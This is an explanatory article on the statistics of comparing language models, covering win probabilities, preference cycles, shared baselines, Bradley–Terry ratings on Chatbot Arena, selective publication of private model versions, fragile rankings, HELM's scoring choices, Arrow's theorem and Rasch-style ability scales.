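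The cycle comes from adding up items that order the models differently, even though the order on each item is consistent and no judge is involved. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with items as the voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces the idea to the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull and applies it to the preferences of language models.

A cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, can only be so strong. All three results can't occur on the same item, so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2 and can't all be above 2/3. If A beats B on 80% of items and B beats C on 80%, A must beat C on at least 60%. Cycles are mainly a risk among models that perform about equally well overall or do well on very different items.

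Cross-item comparisons can form cycles too. *Success-Odds* (2020) gives an example with three dice, whose faces are 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7; 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9; and 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 0.57. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio and the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristics Curve* (2023) found a cycle in survival times from a medical trial with 25,371 participants, though the differences were very small.

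Right-or-wrong scores cannot produce a cycle because, as shown earlier, A's win probability against B is above 0.5 only if A is more accurate. If A is more accurate than B and B is more accurate than C, then A is more accurate than C. A global win probability over several right-or-wrong benchmarks cannot produce a cycle either, provided that every pair is compared on the same benchmarks with the same weights. Averaging several attempts at each item before comparing models makes cycles possible.

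*Success-Odds* suggests comparing each die with a mixture of all three, which gives 0.5 every time. The equivalent for AI models is the average win fraction against all the models in the comparison. This measure sensibly rates A, B and C as level, but it depends on which rivals are included. Someone choosing between A and B should ignore C and use their direct comparison. A leaderboard based on win probabilities should therefore publish the full table of pairwise results next to any ranking.

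### One baseline for everyone

Many testers reduce the number of pairs by comparing every model with the same baseline. Twenty models then need at most 20 comparisons instead of 190. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, used GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline.

With right-or-wrong scores, comparing A and B through a baseline is as precise as comparing them directly. If A, B and the baseline have accuracies a, b and c, the win probabilities against the baseline are 0.5 + (a − c)/2 and 0.5 + (b − c)/2. Their difference is (a − b)/2, so the baseline cancels out. It also cancels on every item, so the standard error is the same as in a direct comparison.

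With graded scores or judges, the choice of baseline can decide the ranking. If C is the baseline in the three-item example, A beats C on one item and B beats C on two, so B ranks above A even though A beats B directly. The other two baselines also reverse the direct result. C ranks above B when A is the baseline, even though B beats C directly, and A ranks above C when B is the baseline, even though C beats A directly.

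A baseline much weaker or stronger than the other models also wastes items. If A and B each beat it on 95% of items, their results can differ on at most 10%, and only those items help show which of the two is better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 baselines on Arena-Hard-v2.0, which uses an AI judge. The best and worst models made poor baselines, and a poor baseline could make the ranking agree much less with human preferences. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

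Every comparison uses the same baseline answers, so if the baseline does unusually badly on the chosen items, every model's estimated win probability goes up. The separate intervals for models A and B include this shared chance variation, so they can overlap even when A is clearly ahead of B. To compare A with B, the tester should subtract their win fractions item by item and calculate the clustered standard error of the mean difference.

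If the only question is which of nine models beat the baseline, there are nine comparisons to correct for, instead of the 45 between all pairs. Dunnett's 1955 method accounts for the shared baseline and gives a multiplier of about 2.69, instead of Tukey's 3.16.

Xu and colleagues compared all 20 of their models with one another and rated them with the Bradley–Terry model. This raised the rank correlation with a large public leaderboard from 0.950 to 0.964, a small gain for many more comparisons. They also propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents near its estimated strength, so it needs only about five comparisons on a leaderboard of 20.

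### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each competitor one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The odds that A beats B are then e^(a − b), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds in each pairing are 1.5. A's odds against C must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win probability of 0.69, even if A and C are never compared directly. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 and a 100-point gap means a win probability of 0.64.

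Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. At these strengths, each AI model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, usually with a tie counted as half a win. The method needs results that connect all the AI models. If one has never lost, its best-fitting strength is infinite. *CoArena* (2026), a design for a public leaderboard of AI agents, therefore adds a small penalty that keeps strengths finite.

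The model is useful when many pairs have few or no direct comparisons, because it also uses results against common opponents. But it assumes that one strength per AI model is enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that such a model cannot represent a cycle, because if A's strength is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's must be above C's. In the three-item example, each AI model wins half its matches, so all three get the same strength and the predicted win probability is 0.5 for every pair. The true values are 0.67, and more data of the same kind will not correct the prediction.

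The result is worse if some pairs meet more often than others. Suppose A and B play 80% of all matches and the other two pairs play 10% each, with the same cycle as before. The fitted ratings put A 98 Elo points above B, with C halfway between them. If B and C play most of the matches instead, B comes first. The leader depends on how often each pair plays, even though no model has changed. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, an uneven schedule affects only the precision of the ratings.

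*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the statistical model fits 1.8 million votes on 129 AI models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly better. The bigger problem was with closely related AI models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that named a winner, but their results against common opponents implied 60.3%.

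When two versions of the same model were compared, the log odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, so a predicted win probability of 55% becomes 57% and one of 70% becomes 76%. The 95% interval for this factor, from resampling whole families of models, was 1.20 to 1.76. The factor falls to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win. A likely explanation is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters who see a difference tend to agree about it. Correcting for this factor barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

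The Bradley–Terry model seems good enough for a rough ranking of chatbots. It is less reliable for judging whether a new version beats the old one, which is often what developers care about most. With enough direct comparisons between the two versions, developers can estimate the probability that the new one wins without assuming anything about other models.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) report in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* that the Bradley–Terry model may also need a lot of data when ties are common. They compared three AI models that gave random answers, and the Bradley–Terry ranking favoured one of them. Any finite sample will put some model first, so the ratings need intervals.

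### Voters in public arenas

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for one. Unlike on a benchmark, each prompt usually goes to just one pair of models, so resampling prompts would be mostly the same as resampling individual votes. The votes are still not independent, because one person can cast many. For example, someone who dislikes long answers will repeatedly vote against models that write them.

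*CoArena* therefore treats the voter as the cluster. The calculation resembles the four steps for clustered items, but it starts from the difference between each vote's actual and predicted result, and it requires more voters than strengths to estimate. For example, if only three people cast all 211 votes in a hypothetical comparison of five agents, *CoArena* would publish no interval.

Prompts can also be clusters, because people often ask the same things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 prompts that Chatbot Arena sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates would have cut the total by about 20%.

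### Which pairs get the votes

Arenas do not choose pairs evenly. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena, which runs the arena, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

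Popular models get more precise ratings because they are paired more often. If two models play only each other, *CoArena* calculates that the 95% interval for the gap between them extends at least 68 Elo points on either side of the estimate after 100 votes, and at least 22 after 1,000. An arena can also direct votes to pairs whose gap is still uncertain. Bakshi and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry fit remains valid when it does, because the choice of pair depends only on votes already counted.

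Stopping as soon as one model looks better makes false findings more likely. Testing two equal models at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of votes finds a false difference about 14% of the time. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. The method keeps one for each model and stops when either reaches 20. If the models differ, the chance of picking the worse one is then at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results.

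The method also chooses prompts that are likely to reveal a difference, so the votes must be weighted. Suppose two prompts matter equally, and voters prefer model A 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. A's win probability is then 0.75. If the tester uses the first prompt 80% of the time, A's raw share of wins is 0.84. Weighting each vote by its prompt's intended share divided by its actual share restores 0.75. In the paper's experiments, the full method ranked models using about 7% to 22% of the evaluation budget.

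Retiring models can also distort the ratings if the prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues estimate that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left the arena in 2023 keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

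### Publishing only the best of many versions

Developers can test unreleased models on the arena and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025. They argue that this inflates ratings, because the highest-rated version is often a lucky one. If 27 identical models are each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

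To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because picking the higher of two noisy scores is exactly what creates the bias. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.)

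LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. Votes cast after a model's release did not influence which version was chosen, so they reduce the effect of the lucky votes that did. If a quarter of a model's votes come from private testing, the 20 points shrink to 5. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but LMArena objects that this number depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes arrive. It also planned to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

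If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because testing helps a developer find the best one. The part due to luck shrinks only if new data keep coming in. A fixed benchmark gets no new items, so the published score stays too high.

Yang and Chen calculate how large a lead must be to allow for hidden versions. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because chance affects the scores of near-copies in mostly the same way. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. A lead must then be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to count as evidence, compared with 1.64 for a single version in a one-sided test. Outsiders rarely know how many versions there were or how similar they were, so they also calculate, under different assumptions, how many hidden versions there could be before a given lead no longer counts as evidence.

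### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
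| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes determined which of two GPT-4 versions ranked first. In each vote, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such losses have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model because they are unexpected. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, it falls 0.95 wins short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally strong model.

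These are the most damaging votes that a search could find, and removing two random votes would rarely matter. The result mainly means that the two models were practically level. A model that wins half of 4,000 independent votes gains or loses about 32 wins by luck, so a two-vote lead is well within the margin of error. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges.

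An interval would usually reveal a tie like this, but Huang and colleagues found that rankings that account for intervals can also be fragile. In some arenas, one model was the sole leader in such a ranking, but removing a small fraction of the votes ended its sole lead.

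## When does a win fraction say more than an averaged score, and when less?

Comparing only two models avoids most of the problems of leaderboards, but the tester must still choose between a win fraction and an averaged score. If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent. The choice matters for graded scores, running times and other results that vary by degree.

### Changes of scale

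Suppose models A and B each speed up three programs, which originally took 10, 20 and 125 seconds. The table gives the new running times in seconds, as base-10 logarithms, and as shares of the original time.

| Program | A, seconds | B, seconds | A, log | B, log | A, share | B, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
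| 3 | 100 | 60 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 35.7 | 24.7 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

B has the lower mean in seconds, but A has the lower mean on the other two scales. A is faster on two of the three programs on every scale, so its win fraction stays at 0.67.

The averages conflict because they weight each lead differently. In the average of seconds, B's 40-second lead on program 3 outweighs A's leads of 2 and 5 seconds. In the average of logarithms, taking half as long counts the same on a short program as on a long one, and A takes half as long as B on two programs.

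These averages are all correct. Someone who runs the three programs one after another waits 107 seconds with A's versions and 74 with B's, so for them the mean in seconds is the right summary and the win fraction is misleading. The win fraction is safer when nobody can say which scale matters, as with marks from a rubric.

Dividing by the original time rescales each program by a different amount. Same-item wins stay the same, because both models' times on a program are divided by the same number. Cross-item wins can change unless every item is converted in the same way. In this example, A's cross-item win probability is 0.56 with times in seconds and 0.67 with times as shares of the original.

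Averaging over benchmarks also requires putting their scores on a common scale, which win probabilities don't need. In March 2025 Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the HELM leaderboards, launched HELM Capabilities, which averages five benchmarks. Four of them have scores from 0 to 1. On the fifth, WildBench, AI judges mark conversations from 1 to 10, and the centre converts 1 to 0 and 10 to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674. That lead equals about 0.23 WildBench points, or 11 of the 448 questions in GPQA, a science benchmark. If the centre had instead converted 6 to 0 and 9 to 1, each WildBench point would have counted three times as much.

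### The size of a win

Suppose model A scores 81 and model B scores 80 on each of nine items, but on a tenth A scores 0 and B scores 80. A's win fraction is 0.9, but its mean score is 72.9 against B's 80. If scores run from 0 to 100 and there are no ties, a win fraction of 0.9 can occur with any average difference between 10 points in B's favour and 90 points in A's.

Whether the average or the win fraction is the better summary depends on why A scored zero. If A deleted the user's files, the average is better, because the win fraction counts the most important result as only one loss in ten. The win fraction is better if the tester's server crashed while A was answering, since the zero then counts as a single loss, however much it lowers the average.

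Levtsov and Ustalov found an example of the first problem among nine programs that detect toxic comments. Each program gives every comment a number from 0 to 1, and in each comparison the program whose number is closer to the correct label wins. XGBoost was the least accurate, with 75.4% of comments right against 89.5% for the best, yet it had the highest Bradley–Terry strength because it answered only 0 or 1. Its correct answers matched the label exactly, so it beat any rival that had answered, say, 0.98. Each wrong answer was as far from the label as possible but still counted as only one loss to each rival.

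Rounding every program's answers to 0 or 1 solved this problem. It turned 88% of comparisons into ties, and the rank correlation between Bradley–Terry strength and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93. (The experiment has a weakness. Levtsov and Ustalov had no answer key for these comments, so they used the programs' own majority vote.)

Another of their experiments shows the opposite risk. Six systems had rewritten texts to reverse their emotional tone. Levtsov and Ustalov made a spoiled copy of each system by adding long random strings to 5% of its outputs, and then ranked all twelve. When ranked by mean edit distance (the average number of changes needed to turn an output into the reference text), five of the six spoiled copies came behind every original. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, the spoiled copy of the best system came second, and the others stayed close to their originals.

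The Bradley–Terry ranking changed little because spoiling 5% of a system's answers can lower its win fraction against any rival by at most 0.05. This limit is helpful if the strings are a formatting glitch, but not if they are a serious fault.

A mean can also be robust if the score is bounded. On chrF, which measures text similarity from 0 to 100, the best system's mean fell only from 81.3 to 80.0, because 5% of answers can lower it by at most 5 points. The edit distance was so sensitive because one answer can add thousands to it.

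A large margin on one benchmark can also decide which model has the highest average. Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities although other models were best on four of the five benchmarks. Stanford CRFM attributes the lead mainly to a high score on the fifth, Omni-MATH, which tests competition mathematics. That lead may matter to someone who needs a model for mathematics, but the separate scores are more useful for choosing a model for other tasks.

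Reporting both the win fraction and the mean difference requires no extra testing. If one model wins more items but the other has the higher mean score, the tester should look at the items with the largest differences, because those items caused the disagreement.

### Precision

Ignoring the size of wins usually makes a comparison less precise, but not always. Suppose A and B are scored on n unrelated items, and the difference between their scores on each item has a symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on a small advantage δ for A.

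- The mean difference is about δ, with a standard error of σ/√n. The advantage is therefore δ√n/σ standard errors.
- The win fraction is about 0.5 + f(0)δ, where f(0) is the height of the distribution's curve at zero. Its standard error is about 0.5/√n, so the advantage is 2f(0)δ√n standard errors.

The square of the second figure divided by the first is the *efficiency* of the win fraction:

efficiency = 4 f(0)² σ².

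Relative efficiency is the standard way to compare the sign test, which counts wins, with the paired t-test, which uses the mean difference. An efficiency of 0.5 means that the sign test needs twice as many items as the t-test to detect the same small advantage.

| Distribution of the score differences | Efficiency of counting wins | Items needed to match 1,000 with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all sizes up to a limit equally common) | 1/3, or 0.33 | 3,000 |
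| Normal (bell curve) | 2/π, or 0.64 | about 1,570 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 2 | 500 |

Counting wins is more precise in the Laplace case because a few very large differences make the mean unstable. Graded benchmarks may sometimes be similar, if two models get nearly the same mark on most items and very different marks on a few. A tester can use results from earlier models, rather than from A and B, to check which summary puts the difference more standard errors from zero.

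Cross-item comparisons lose less efficiency. For two unrelated groups with normally distributed scores, the rank-sum test, which uses the cross-item win probability, has an efficiency of 3/π, or about 0.95, relative to the t-test. The efficiency is slightly lower when both models answer the same items, because their scores are correlated. It is 0.92 at a correlation of 0.5 and no lower than 0.87 at any correlation. But Hand's paradox shows that someone who chooses a model by its cross-item win probability can choose the wrong one.

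Clustering reduces the disadvantage of counting wins. If the score differences are normal with an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the wins and losses have an intracluster correlation of only (2/π) × arcsin(0.1), or 0.064, so their design effect is smaller.

| Items per cluster | Design effect, mean difference | Design effect, win fraction | Efficiency of counting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
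| 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 0.95 |

When each passage has a hundred questions, most of the uncertainty comes from which passages the benchmark happens to contain. That uncertainty affects both the win fraction and the mean score, so the win fraction's lower precision within each passage matters little. On benchmarks with a few large clusters, precision is therefore a weak reason to prefer the mean.

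### Choosing the interval separately

An averaged score can also have a cluster-adjusted interval, using Miller's formula for score differences. The formula for combining benchmarks works for averaged scores as well, once they are on a common scale. A fair comparison therefore gives both summaries the same kind of interval, so that the win probability isn't credited for an adjustment that either can have.

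The announcement of HELM Capabilities, for example, gives mean scores to three decimal places without intervals. If a model gets about 60% of GPQA's 448 questions right, the standard error of that score is 0.023. GPQA is one of five benchmarks, so it alone contributes about 0.005 to the standard error of the model's mean. That contribution is as large as the gap between first and second place. Adding an interval would fix this, whichever summary the leaderboard uses.

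Win fractions have the advantage that no single item can dominate the standard error, because each item counts for a value between 0 and 1. With scores that have no upper limit, such as edit distances or running times, a few extreme items can make the interval for a mean unreliable even on a fairly large benchmark.

### Why HELM stopped counting wins

The original HELM leaderboard, from November 2022, ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of other models it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average across benchmarks.

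HELM kept this measure about a year later in a smaller version, *HELM Lite*. Liang, Mai and colleagues explained there that plain averages are easy to understand, but that averaging different kinds of metrics is "dubious semantically". A mean win rate makes sense even when the benchmarks have different units. They said its main drawback is that it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

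Perlitz and colleagues showed that this could change the order of the top models. HELM's two leading models at the time, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker model, Cohere Medium. The next table extends a small example of theirs. It compares models X and Y on three benchmarks, then adds two weaker models, the first scoring 9 on every benchmark and the second 8.5.

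| | Scores | Mean score | Mean win rate, X and Y only | With one weaker model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Y | 12, 12, 8 | 10.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As weaker models are added, X moves from behind Y to level with it and then ahead, although neither model's scores have changed. This happens because X beats the weaker models on all three benchmarks, while Y loses to them on the third. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but score a little lower on everything, so they give it extra wins. A developer could also gain wins deliberately by submitting many slightly worse copies of a model.

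A win probability between two models avoids the problem because it uses only their own answers. A global win probability also avoids it, but an average win fraction against all other models does not.

Later HELM leaderboards replaced win fractions with mean scores. In November 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averaged scores from five safety benchmarks, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When Stanford CRFM launched HELM Capabilities four months later, it gave two reasons for the change. Win fractions depend on which models are compared, and small changes in a score can reverse ranks.

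To see the second problem, suppose a model gains one percentage point on one of five benchmarks with items marked right or wrong, and thereby passes five of its 21 rivals. Its mean win rate rises by 0.048 (5/21 divided by 5), while its averaged score rises by only 0.002 and its global win probability against any one rival by only 0.001. Mean win rate rises so much because it reduces each benchmark to a single win or loss against each rival. An item-level win probability combines hundreds of small results, so this objection mostly does not apply to it, except on graded items where two models nearly tie.

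HELM Arabic, a leaderboard from December 2025, also reports mean scores. The HELM project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its software documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Ranking more than two models

The trouble with mean win rate is an example of a general problem in *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine many rankings into one. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

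- It gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, not on any third option.
- No single voter always decides the result.

On a leaderboard, the options are models, and the voters can be items, benchmarks or metrics. Mean win rate breaks the third condition. Comparing each pair of models by majority vote meets that condition but can break the first, because the results may form a cycle. A global win probability has the same weakness, since it is in effect a weighted majority vote of the items. Averaged scores avoid both problems because they use the sizes of the differences as well as the order, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them. However, the scores must be on comparable scales. With only two models, the conditions do not conflict,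 and majority voting meets all of them.

In 2021, Peyrard and colleagues argued in *Better than Average* that averages ignore the fact that systems answer the same items. They reanalysed 296 evaluations of language systems, and in about 30% of them, the choice between averages and pairwise methods changed which system came first. This result doesn't show which method was right. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues proposed the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings on the separate benchmarks. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the benchmarks differ in how they rank models, the more easily irrelevant changes can alter the overall ranking.

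Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at how often such problems occur in practice. They used HELM's results on the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU and let metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length vote on the models. On formal logic, for example, the three metrics ranked three models as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
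| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

By majority, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging the ranks instead, which gives the same order as mean win rate, removes the cycles but makes the order of two models depend on which others are included. On world history, adding Llama 2 to 15 other models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

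These counts make the problem look more common than it is, because finding one cycle among many possible sets of models is enough for a subject to count. Gordienko and colleagues also examined nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, with three to five models each. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, against 66.6% for random rankings. With three metrics, the result depended on how much they had in common:

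| Metrics | Consistent majority rankings |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100.0% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

This fits the trade-off that Zhang and Hardt described. Speed and accuracy often conflict, whereas benchmarks of ability tend to favour the same models. Cycles in global win probabilities are therefore probably rarer than in the last row, though nobody seems to have measured this.

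When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40, a single winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19. A leaderboard based on win probabilities could also report a winner or a shortlist when the models have no consistent ranking.

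### Estimating an underlying ability

A third option is to treat all the results as signs of one hidden quantity, the model's *ability*. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with questions as the opponents. Stanford CRFM fitted it in June 2025 to the answers of 183 AI models to more than 78,000 questions from 22 data sets. To test it, the researchers held back some of the answers and predicted which would be correct. If one picks a correct and an incorrect answer at random from those held back, the Rasch model had given the correct one the higher chance about 83% of the time. (This figure is itself a win probability.)

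When all AI models answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their averaged scores do, because its estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers. The Rasch model becomes useful when they answer different questions. Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 0 and another has difficulty 2. An AI model with ability 1 should get 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If model A took only the easy benchmark and got 73%, and model B took only the hard one and got 27%, their estimated abilities are the same. A same-item win probability can't be computed for A and B because they have no items in common. The difficulties have to be estimated from the results of other AI models that took both benchmarks.

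The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how steeply scores rise with ability. This allows comparisons between models from different years, even though the benchmarks of 2023 are now too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI calculates, for example, that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The index is still in use, and its data include GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. The data also give an interval for each model's score.

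An ability scale also gives more weight to small leads on nearly solved benchmarks. A lead of 99% to 97% gives A a win probability of only 0.51, but it is a gap of 1.12 on the Rasch scale, slightly more than the gap between 50% and 75%. This may be a better measure of progress, but it makes the result very sensitive to errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 1% of the questions and A answers every question correctly, A scores 99% instead of 100%, and a score of 100% corresponds to infinite ability.

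The main assumption is that a single number can describe a model. If A is better at coding and B at reading, their estimated abilities depend on which benchmarks each was tested on. A developer who publishes only coding results for A will make it look better than B at everything. The method also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for all models of the same ability, which fails if one model has seen the questions in training. An averaged score over shared benchmarks has related weaknesses, but it only summarises existing results, whereas an ability estimate also predicts results on benchmarks the model was never tested on.
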